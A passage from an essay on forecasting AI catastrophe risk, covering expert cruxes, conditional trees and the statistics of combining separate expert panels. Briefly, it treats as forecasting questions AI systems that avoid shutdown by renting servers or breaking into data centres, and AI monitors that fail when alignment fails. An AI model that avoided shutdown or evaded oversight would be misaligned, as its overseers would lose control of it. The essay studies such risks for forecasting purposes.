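The camps might instead have expected different things to happen in the next few years. In that case, finding out what happens by 2030 should bring them closer together. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question. The organisers selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four for forecasts of about an hour.

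For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to come true and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then calculated the risk of catastrophe if it did not. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table gives the answers of two participants under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Of the 121 possible pairs with one person from each camp, they were the median pair for how much this crux would reduce disagreement.

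| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if there is a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if there is no finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Calculating the expected gap requires a single probability for the finding, so the researchers took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds. Blake's odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315 ÷ 0.685 = 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, about one point less than before.

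The published figure is 1.2 points because Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a rise from 15% to 18%. On that scale, the crux removes 5.35% of the disagreement, and 5.35% of 22.7 points is 1.2.

The expected gap shrinks even this much only because Blake thinks the crux, a METR finding of these abilities, is less likely than Yael does. Yael's own expected risk stays at 22.9% (0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%), because a consistent forecaster cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If METR did report these abilities, the gap would widen. It would narrow only if 2030 passed without such a finding and Yael became less worried.

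No single near-term question explains much of the disagreement. Several together might explain more, but nobody asked the participants how they would react to a combination of events.

### What would change each camp's mind?

The next table gives the median answers to five of the cruxes. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it happens (concerned / sceptics) |
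|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar organisation finds the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| AI kills 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, then causes a disaster at least ten times that size within three years | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% |
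| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

If we treat the METR finding as one step and a catastrophe after it as the next, the concerned camp's medians multiply to 6.25% and the sceptics' to 0.01%. Assigning one step to each camp gives 0.25%, whichever camp gets which step. Switching camps at either step changes the total by a factor of 25.

Some of the 25-fold gap at the later step could exist because the two camps pictured different events, even though both assumed the same finding. One sceptic pointed out that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards. Someone who already expects AI to be dangerous may instead imagine a system that a government cannot switch off.

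Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned camp's was the one about alignment researchers, whose answer would not change the median sceptic's forecast at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change of mind as a sign of important new evidence only when they trusted the people who had changed their minds.

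Some of the conditional answers were unstable. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two escalating disasters. When the organisers asked again and recommended about an hour, the median was 17%, below the 23% for a world without the disasters. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. Specialists who answer dozens of conditional questions quickly might reverse some of their answers with more time.

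### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. A "bad outcome" in the next table means that AI causes human extinction, halves the population or reduces median well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
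| Bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Bad outcome at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the point that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. But the two camps had different catastrophes in mind. For the period before 2100, the sceptics mostly feared very low well-being, giving a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause it and a 2.5% chance that it would come about without anyone intending it. The concerned camp mostly feared extinction, and gave a 12% chance that AI would cause it intentionally, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. If a step were worded only as "severe harm from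 AI", two panels could give similar answers about different events.

The two camps gave similar forecasts for whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so it would hardly matter which camp forecast that step. They disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics thought that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its intelligence for a long time, that some important tasks would still need people, and that companies and governments might hold back from deploying it. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% from the concerned camp. Roboticists and economists know something about these questions, so part of the disagreement may be about facts that nobody can check by 2030.

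### How much evidence does a catastrophe need?

Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from humanity's long survival and how slowly things usually change. They wanted to see real systems behave dangerously before giving much weight to theories about them. The concerned camp started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived, and was more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

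The camps also break the question into steps differently. One concerned participant observed that sceptics list everything that must go wrong for people to die out, while concerned participants list everything that must go right for people to survive. If there are five steps, each with a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all five happen is about 17%. That makes the chance of extinction 17% if the steps lead to extinction, but 83% if they are the steps needed for survival. Organisers who write the list of steps may therefore favour one outlook before they assign any steps to experts.

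One sceptic estimated a probability for each of Carlsmith's steps, and the product was about a hundredth of their direct forecast. They then lowered the direct forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%.

The evidence for this explanation is less direct than the evidence about cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the explanation mainly from participants' comments, and they do not know why the two camps reason differently.

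### Letting experts choose the steps

Organisers can also use specialists' knowledge to choose the steps and let other people forecast them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to do this between May 2022 and October 2023. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change their estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Most interviews produced a series of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions.

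Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. The researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question has little value to someone who thinks the event almost impossible, even if the event would change their mind completely. The scale runs from 0%, for a question whose answer would change nothing, to 100%, for one whose answer would settle whether AI causes extinction.

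The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%. Among ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, the best scored 0.28%. For questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

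The comparison favours the interviews somewhat, because popular questions may have nothing to do with extinction. The sample was also small, and participants made some of the forecasts in a minute or less. Still, the comparison suggests that experts can identify steps that matter to people who disagree with them. The superforecasters mostly valued questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about alignment. A question scores highly if its answer would change someone's forecast, whether or not the new forecast would be more accurate.

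### Which cruxes can we check in late 2026?

Nearly all of the collaboration's cruxes run to 2030, but the question about mathematics already looks settled. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize Problem. AI has since found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A panel would still have to agree that AI supplied the key pieces, but unlike the similar LEAP question, this one doesn't depend on the Clay Mathematics Institute.

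The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics were closer. But the result should barely affect their dispute. In 2023, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved such a problem and 24% if it did not. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. A breakthrough in AI's abilities can surprise both camps and still be weak evidence about the later steps.

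However, people may not react as they predicted. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts within weeks because politicians were paying more attention to AI.

As with the tournament's Olympiad question, an early check of most of the other cruxes, including the METR one, would favour whoever expected the events to happen.

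### Later work by opposing authors

A more recent collaboration also failed to find a useful near-term crux. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, while *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. Authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

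In November 2025, Asterisk Magazine published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. They agreed that AI would probably soon master most existing benchmarks, that alignment remained unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029, but that the world would not stay normal if it arrived within a decade. They disagreed about whether developers could build such a system in the lab or would need slow feedback from the real world.

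People who disagree about the distant future can still make correlated errors about the next few years, so their agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the Navier–Stokes solution already makes that forecast look doubtful.

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side called its biggest disagreement with the other side "paradigmatic". The *AI 2027* side expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and eventually overcome the obstacles that the other side considered decisive. The joint essay said that its authors were working on measurements that would show which future was approaching.

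### Does matching import an outlook?

Suppose organisers ask how likely a catastrophe is if METR finds the three dangerous abilities. The concerned camp's median is 25% and the sceptics' is 1%. If the difference came from one fact, such as how well emergency shutdowns work, the organisers could assign the step to the people who know most about shutdowns. But if it comes from a general belief about how suddenly the world can change, no profession is clearly the expert, and the organisers' choice of panel would largely determine the answer. An all-steps design would not remove either outlook, but it would show how much the answer depends on which one a forecaster holds.

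The main objection is that the organisers chose the camps because they disagreed. People with intermediate views might have shared more assumptions and changed their minds more easily. Profession also overlapped with outlook, since most sceptics were superforecasters and most of the concerned camp were AI specialists. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their interviews. Neither study can show whether forecasting experience makes people sceptical, whether working on AI safety makes them worried, or whether people choose work that suits their existing outlook.

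Members of the same camp also disagreed. Participants considered how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 thought the risk would rise, eight thought it would fall, and four saw no effect. The concerned camp split six to five, with the majority expecting less risk because such growth might show that people could control powerful AI. Organisers could start to separate the effects of profession and outlook by asking worried and unworried members of each profession to forecast the same step.

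## When can answers from separate panels be multiplied, and do their errors compound?

In a matched design, nobody has to have a view on the whole chain. Security specialists forecast attacks, biologists forecast deaths, and the organisers multiply the answers. The result may be one that nobody would reach after seeing all the panels' evidence.

After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, European institutes began building RODOS, a computer system to help plan for nuclear accidents. It linked separate models of a radioactive release, its spread through the air and its effects on people, animals and plants. These models often contained judgements from groups of scientists with very different knowledge. As Smith, Barons and Leonelli explain in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (2015), the models ended up passing only average estimates to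 one another, which effectively ignored how uncertain those estimates were.

### Four conditions for combining panels

In *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference*, Leonelli, Barons and Smith (2018) worked out when panels can answer separately and still produce answers that fit together. They imagine a single person, the "supraBayesian", who adopts each panel's beliefs about its own subject and reasons consistently from them.

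Each panel estimates a quantity θ, such as the probability of its step. The panels first need a structural consensus, meaning they agree on the variables and which depend on which, though not necessarily on any numbers. In the biological weapon example from the first section, they might agree that an AI system's abilities affect both the chance of an attack and the number of deaths.

The other four conditions concern evidence. In the table, θi is the quantity panel i estimates, θ−i stands for the quantities the other panels estimate, and θ stands for all the panels' quantities. S is the evidence every panel shares, Ki is the evidence panel i uses for its own step, K is all the Ki together, and T is all the evidence the panels agree to admit. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

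| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Delegable | T ⊥ θ, given S and K | Nothing matters beyond the shared evidence and what each panel knows about its own step |
| Separately informed | Ki ⊥ θ−i, given S and θi | A panel's evidence about its own step reveals nothing more about the other steps |
| Cutting | K ⊥ θi, given S, Ki and θ−i | No other panel is using evidence that panel i would also want for its own step |
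| Commonly separated | θ1, θ2 and so on are independent, given S | With only the shared evidence, learning the true value for one step would not change the estimate for another |

Their first theorem applies when the panels have a structural consensus and meet all four conditions. The supraBayesian then needs only the beliefs that each panel formed on its own, because seeing all the panels' evidence would lead to the same assessment.

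A second theorem deals with new data. Panels that start in this position stay in it if and only if the likelihood, which measures how well different values of θ explain the data, splits into one factor per panel:

likelihood of θ = (a function of θ1) × (a function of θ2) × …

Each new result must therefore split into parts that are each relevant to only one step. Both theorems are about consistency, so panels could meet every condition and still be badly wrong.

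### What multiplication leaves out

A panel that answers 20% may be sure that the chance is 20%, or may think that it is either 10% or 30% without knowing which. The difference doesn't affect the forecast for a single step, but it can matter a great deal when the organisers multiply the answers for two steps.

Write E(θ1) for the average of the values that θ1 might have, and d1 for the amount by which the true value differs from that average. Then θ1 = E(θ1) + d1, and likewise θ2 = E(θ2) + d2. Multiplying the two and averaging removes the terms that contain only one d, because each d averages zero. The average of d1 × d2 remains, and statisticians call it the covariance:

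E(θ1θ2) = E(θ1) × E(θ2) + Cov(θ1, θ2)

The expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values plus the covariance, so organisers who multiply two panels' averages leave out the covariance. If the two quantities tend to be high together, the covariance is positive and the result is too low.

In the biological weapon example, the chance of an attack was 20% if the AI system exists, and the chance of more than a million deaths was 10% if there is an attack. Suppose the system is equally likely to be strong or weak. With a strong system, the two chances are 30% and 18%. With a weak one, they are 10% and 2%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, which multiply to 2%. But the chance of a catastrophe is 5.4% with a strong system and 0.2% with a weak one, which average to 2.8%. The difference of 0.8 percentage points is the covariance of the two chances. After multiplying by the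 50% chance that the system exists, the forecast for the whole chain is 1.4% instead of 1%.

This does not contradict the chain rule, because 10% was the wrong answer to the last question. Suppose the system exists in 1,000 futures. It is strong in 500 of them, and 150 of those have an attack. It is weak in the other 500, and 50 of those have an attack. Three quarters of the attacks therefore involve a strong system, and the chance of more than a million deaths, given an attack, is 14%. Multiplying 20% by 14% gives the correct 2.8%. But to reach 14%, the biologists would have to know how much more often strong systems lead to attacks, and in a matched design the security specialists are the ones who know that.

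Nuclear engineers call a version of this problem "state-of-knowledge correlation", and guidance from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, covers it. If two identical pumps have the same unknown failure rate, equally likely to be 1% or 3%, squaring the average of 2% gives a 0.04% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 0.05%, because a high rate would apply to both pumps.

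Leonelli and colleagues give an example in which multiplying the panels' answers overstates the risk. One panel estimates how often a food becomes poisonous, and another estimates how often a safety check fails. (They describe the second event as the check detecting the contamination, but the public is exposed only if the check fails, so the table counts failures.) An experiment produces 100 results.

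| | Check works | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food is safe | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Food is poisonous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The first panel sees only that half the food was poisonous, and the second only that half the checks failed. If neither panel favoured high or low values beforehand, each answers 50%, and the product is 25%. Someone who saw the whole table would put the chance of exposure at about 5%, because the checks failed mostly on safe food. The second panel could have avoided the mistake by looking only at the 50 poisonous cases, where the check failed 10% of the time, but it never saw which cases those were. The experiment also does not meet the condition of the second theorem, because its results do not split into one part for each panel.

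If the pattern were reversed and 45 checks failed on poisonous food, the correct answer would be about 0.45, and the product of 0.25 would be too low. The reversed pattern seems more likely for AI misuse, because abilities that make attacks easier probably also make them deadlier.

Organisers who only want to multiply averages do not need all four conditions. Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, show that when a result depends on products of two panels' quantities, it is enough for each such pair to have zero covariance, meaning that E(θ1θ2) = E(θ1) × E(θ2). They also require agreement about "who is expert about what", meaning that everyone adopts the designated panel's beliefs as their own. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration would probably not have accepted this requirement.

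### Does an AI risk chain meet the conditions?

In the biological weapon example, none of the three panels (machine learning researchers, security specialists and biologists) knows how capable future AI will be, and this affects all three steps.

Agreement on the structure seems achievable, because people can agree that capability matters at every step without agreeing how much. They may still disagree about which steps to include, as the two camps in the adversarial collaboration did.

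The evidence is harder to separate. Suppose some of the machine learning researchers work for an AI company and have seen unpublished tests of how well its model plans biology experiments. They don't need those results for their own step, but the biologists would want them for theirs, so the panels are not delegable. Some of the benchmarks the researchers use to forecast when the system will arrive also measure knowledge of virology, which violates the cutting condition. And if the biologists run a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, the panels are not separately informed, because the results are also evidence of the model's general ability and therefore of how tempting it would be to attackers.

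Organisers can greatly reduce these three problems by giving every panel the same evidence before it forecasts. But specialists then have to read material from outside their field, which matching them to steps was supposed to avoid.

Even when panels share evidence, the steps remain linked because nobody knows how capable future systems will be. If we learned that attacks were surprisingly likely, we would suspect a strong system and expect more deaths. Organisers can handle this by asking each panel for one answer assuming a strong system and another assuming a weak one. They then multiply within each case (30% × 18% and 10% × 2%) and average the results, which gives the correct 2.8%. Karger and colleagues' three scenarios for AI progress would allow a similar calculation. The method requires more answers from each panel, a forecast of how likely each case is, and definitions of "strong"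 and "weak" narrow enough that little variation remains within each. Factors other than capability can also affect both steps. For example, a government that reacts quickly could both prevent attacks and limit deaths.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives an example of dependence between steps that is about losing control of AI rather than misuse. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had described four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people might ban such systems, the systems might have safe goals (alignment), or people might detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%.

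Grossi argues that even someone who knows nothing about the safeguards should not use 50% for the last one, oversight. Some oversight methods use AI to watch other AI, which works only if the watching AI is aligned. If half of the possible methods are of this kind and alignment fails, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and the total rises to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on alignment, a third depend on a ban, and the rest depend on neither, the chance that oversight works is one in six and the total is 10.4%.

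The fractions are placeholders, and Grossi admits that treating unknown possibilities as equally likely is controversial. A simple reply is that the original 50% was already conditional on alignment having failed, so a careful forecaster would have allowed for the lost methods. But a separate panel on oversight could easily overlook this loss, particularly if its members develop methods that assume some trustworthy AI is available.

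In another of Grossi's examples, people try a safeguard and then lose it. If a partial ban greatly reduced research but a powerful system emerged anyway, the methods for controlling it might be out of date. The oversight panel would therefore need to know whether anyone had seriously attempted a ban, as well as that it had failed.

### How errors compound

Answers that fit together perfectly can still be wrong. Their errors are easy to combine if they are measured as factors, as they were in the experiments on estimating quantities. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log error of the product is the sum of the log errors at each step.

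Suppose that there are n steps, that the log error at each has a standard deviation of σ, and that any two of these errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the log product is

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

The first term adds up the steps' separate contributions. The second comes from correlated errors between pairs of steps, and it grows much faster as the chain gets longer. With six steps, the formula gives 6σ² + 30ρσ². If an error of one standard deviation is a factor of 2, σ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

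| Correlation (ρ) | Variance of the log product | Typical error of the product | Typical range of forecasts if the correct value is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6σ² | Factor of 5.5 | 0.18% to 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 9σ² | Factor of 8 | 0.13% to 8% |
| 0.5 | 21σ² | Factor of 24 | 0.04% to 24% |
| 1 | 36σ² | Factor of 64 | 0.02% to 64% |

The formula works best for small probabilities, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Only two of Carlsmith's six answers, both 40%, could double without passing that limit. In a chain with several likely steps, the answers can err much further downwards than upwards.

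Separate panels can improve a forecast by lowering ρ, the correlation between errors on different steps. If a single panel answers all six steps and ρ is 0.5, the product is typically off by a factor of 24. Six panels with unrelated errors would reduce that to 5.5 without knowing more about their steps than the single panel does. Their product would be no worse than the single panel's even if each panel were off by a factor of about 3.7 on its own step.

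Multiplying the panels' answers works only if their errors are independent, and putting people in separate groups doesn't ensure that. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for instance, both the AI experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

Whether assigning each step to a different panel reduces error depends on the alternative. Suppose that three equally accurate panels could each answer all three steps of a forecast, that every answer is typically off by a factor of 2, and that a panel's errors have a correlation of 0.5 across steps but are unrelated to the other panels' errors. If one panel answers every step, the product is typically off by a factor of 5.5. If each panel answers one step, as in a matched design, the factor is 3.3. If all three panels answer every step and the organisers take the geometric mean of their products, it is 2.7.

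The all-steps design does better here because it averages three opinions on each step. For matching to do better in this example, specialists' typical error on their own step would have to be below a factor of about 1.7, while the other two panels were still off by a factor of 2. The case for matching therefore depends on specialists being sufficiently more accurate in their own field. Independent errors alone don't justify matching, because the all-steps design benefits from them too.

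The steps are rarely equally uncertain, and the most uncertain one can account for most of the error in the product. If six steps have unrelated errors, typically a factor of 1.2 in five of them and a factor of 10 in the sixth, the product is typically off by a factor of 10.4. Perfect answers to the first five would reduce this only to 10, while cutting the error in the sixth to a factor of 5 would reduce it to 5.3. An organiser with a small budget should probably spend it on finding good experts for the most uncertain step.

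Errors compound when the panels' answers are all biased in the same direction. If six answers are each 20% too low, their product is only 26% of the correct value, so a true risk of 4% would be estimated at about 1%. If three were 20% too low and the other three 20% too high, the product would be 88% of the correct value. Adding more people with the same bias to each panel would not reduce the error.

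### How often do experts make the same mistakes?

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured how strongly experts' errors were correlated in 40 panels. The 698 experts had estimated a total of 586 quantities from their own fields, and the true values all later became known. The experts had given ranges as well as best guesses, so Cooke could record where the truth fell within each expert's range. If it was near the top, the expert had guessed too low. The average correlation between experts was 0.39, so when one expert guessed too low, the others tended to as well. In one panel of ten, on carbon dioxide emissions, eight experts erred in the same direction as their colleagues to a degree that chance would rarely produce.

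Correlation on this scale greatly reduces the benefit of a large panel. If N equally good experts make errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent experts. That number cannot exceed 1/ρ however large the panel is, a limit that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives. If ρ is set to Cooke's average of 0.39, ten experts are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, 100 are equivalent to 2.5, and the limit is about 2.6. Cooke's average does not measure exactly the same thing as ρ, so these figures are only a rough guide.

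In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds on the set's precision as "remarkably low".

Adding ten more biologists to a panel of ten would raise its worth only from 2.2 independent experts to 2.4. Adding ten superforecasters instead would double it to 4.4, if they were as accurate as the biologists and their mistakes were unrelated to the biologists' mistakes. A second profession can therefore be valuable even on a step that seems to belong to the first, although the gain shrinks if its members are less accurate or make the same mistakes.

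The most likely reason for correlated errors is that experts reason from the same information. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models five sources of agreement between judges and finds that the correlation between the cues they rely on is central. Exchanging estimates can make this worse. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes earlier work on networks in which an estimate returns to whoever made it as part of someone else's estimate, and they mistake it for new evidence. For example, an AI risk specialist might publish a forecast of 5%, then feel reassured when a panel that took this forecast into account gives a similar number.

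Agreement among experts is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true answer on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be well calibrated in Cooke's more accurate panels but poorly calibrated in the less accurate ones. An organiser who has no known answers to check against cannot tell which kind of panel they have.

The formula for a chain of steps uses a different correlation, the one between errors on different questions. Cooke found that someone who guessed lower than their colleagues on one question was hardly more likely to do so on another, with an average correlation of 0.06. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined all the studies in a database at Delft University of Technology and similarly found that correlations between experts were more common than correlations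 between one expert's answers to different questions. In studies where experts' errors were correlated, statistical models that allowed for this produced better forecasts.

If the same were true of AI risk, giving each step to different people would help little, because one person's errors would already be nearly independent across steps. But it may not be true of AI risk. These studies compared experts with their colleagues, which cannot reveal a bias that the whole panel shares. They also asked mostly about measurable quantities, such as the volume of a volcanic eruption, and a person's general outlook probably has little influence on those estimates. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, by contrast, the concerned camp gave higher answers than the sceptics both for METR finding dangerous abilities and for a catastrophe after such a finding.

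### Experts who answer only some questions

A design can fall between matched and all-steps if people answer only the questions they feel qualified to answer. Simple averaging then causes problems. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, shows this with an example in which three people forecast two events, p and q, and the chance that both happen.

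| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 75% | 60% | – | 67.5% |
| q | 20% | – | 0% | 10% |
| Both p and q | – | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Each person's answers are consistent, but because different people answered each question, the averages give "both" a higher probability than q alone, which is impossible.

Predd and colleagues use the coherent approximation principle, which Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi had proposed. It looks for the set of probabilities that obeys the rules and has the smallest total squared distance from the original answers. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) calls the idea behind it "minimal mutilation". In the example, p stays at 67.5%, while q and "both" move to their midpoint, 15%.

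This correction improves the Brier score whatever happens. For the last two rows, the squared errors of the original averages add up to 0.05 if q does not happen, 0.85 if only q happens, and 1.45 if both p and q happen. The correction lowers these totals to 0.045, 0.745 and 1.445.

Predd and colleagues tested a fast version of the method on five sets of forecasts about share prices, the economy, two basketball games, and local house prices and pollution. Each person had judged 34 events, most of them combinations such as "p and q" or "p or q". The method had a better (lower) Brier score than simple averaging in all five sets, with 0.245 instead of 0.286 for share prices and improvements of 0.005 to 0.015 for the others. The forecasters were mostly students, basketball fans and homeowners, and the researchers had assigned the events at random, so the results don't show how the method performs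 when specialists choose their own questions.

The group's later paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), presents the approach as a way to let experts choose which events to assess, and again reports competitive accuracy on real forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* addresses another problem with the original method, which would adjust a virologist's answer as much as a novice's even though some forecasters deserve more trust than others.

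None of this helps with a strictly matched chain, because any three numbers between 0% and 100% are consistent answers to its three conditional questions, even if the numbers are absurd. Answers can conflict only if the organisers ask overlapping questions. For example, they could ask the security specialists for the chance that the system exists and somebody uses it in an attack, and the biologists for the chance of the whole chain. If the answers were 10% and 14%, at least one would have to be wrong, and the method would set both at 12%. It would do the same if the biologists had answered 14% only because they counted attacks that the security specialists had left out.

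## Do different panels answer the same question?

Two panels' answers can be consistent with the rules of probability even if the panels had different events in mind. A matched design is especially prone to this problem because one panel's outcome becomes the next panel's condition, and the second panel may picture it differently. For example, the machine learning researchers forecast whether an AI system will exist, and the security specialists then assume that it does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees, superforecasters likewise received conditions that came from experts, with the same risk.

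### Two versions of human-level AI

Suppose organisers ask two panels about "human-level AI" without defining it. Panel A takes it to mean AI that does most office work as well as an average professional, and gives this a 60% chance by 2035. Panel B takes it to mean AI that beats the best people at every intellectual task, and gives a 15% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. The organisers multiply the two answers and get 9%.

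Both panels could be exactly right about the AI they had in mind. The table shows 1,000 possible futures, using invented numbers consistent with both answers.

| Most capable AI by 2035 | Futures | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel B's strong version | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Only panel A's weak version | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Neither | 400 | 0% | 0 |

The strong version causes a catastrophe in 3% of all futures, and AI that meets at least the weak definition does so in 3.4%. The 9% is not the probability of either event. If panel B had used the weak definition, it would have answered 5.7% (34 catastrophes in 600 futures), and the product would have been 3.4%.

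The error can also make the combined estimate too low. If panel A had forecast the strong version (20%) and panel B had assumed the weak one (5.7%), the product would have been 1.1%, about a third of the correct figure. Scoring each panel separately would not expose the problem, because each would score well on its own version of the question.

### Thresholds, time windows and mechanisms

Even a careful definition can change from one document to the next. In spring 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes it as AI that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, and does not mention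 cost. A second panel that conditioned its forecast on the footnote's definition would assume a more capable system than the one LEAP forecast.

Outcomes also have thresholds. Morris (2023) invited readers to suggest improvements to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*. One reader, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the tournament's extinction questions required the population to fall to about 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%. Grilo guessed that many participants had instead estimated the chance of losing 99% to 99.99% of humanity, leaving 800,000 to 80 million survivors.

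Panels can also assume different time windows. Suppose that once a dangerous system exists, there is a 2% chance each year that somebody uses it in an attack. Security specialists who consider the ten years after its arrival would answer 18%. But if the organisers want the risk of an attack by 2035 and the system arrives in 2033, only two years remain, and the answer should be 4%. If the system has a 50% chance of arriving, multiplying the two probabilities gives an overall risk of 9% in the first case and 2% in the second.

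The same mistake is possible with the LEAP forecast. Its 80% chance of AGI covers the period to 2100, but the experts' median answers imply only a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 25%). An organiser who multiplied the 80% by another panel's forecast about the 2030s would overstate the first step fourfold.

The mechanism is harder to specify, because two panels can read the same sentence correctly and still imagine different routes to the same event. Suppose there is an 18% chance that the first AI-assisted biological attack comes from amateurs and a 2% chance that it comes from a well-funded group. An amateur attack has a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, and an attack by a well-funded group has a 40% chance. The security specialists correctly answer that the chance of an attack is 20%. The biologists, asked how likely an attack is to kill that many people, picture a well-funded laboratory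 and answer 40%. Multiplying the two answers gives 8%, but the correct figure is 0.98% (0.18 × 1% + 0.02 × 40%).

The adversarial collaboration's question about whether AI could avoid being shut down is similarly ambiguous. An AI system might rent servers from several companies, so that other copies survive if one company switches it off, or it might break into secured data centres, which would take much more skill. A panel that imagined renting servers could reasonably expect far less danger than one that imagined breaking into data centres.

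Panels can interpret the same question differently even when they read it carefully. The groups in METR's pilot disagreed about whether a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and one of Carlsmith's superforecasters found two meanings in "strategic awareness".

### All tasks or all occupations

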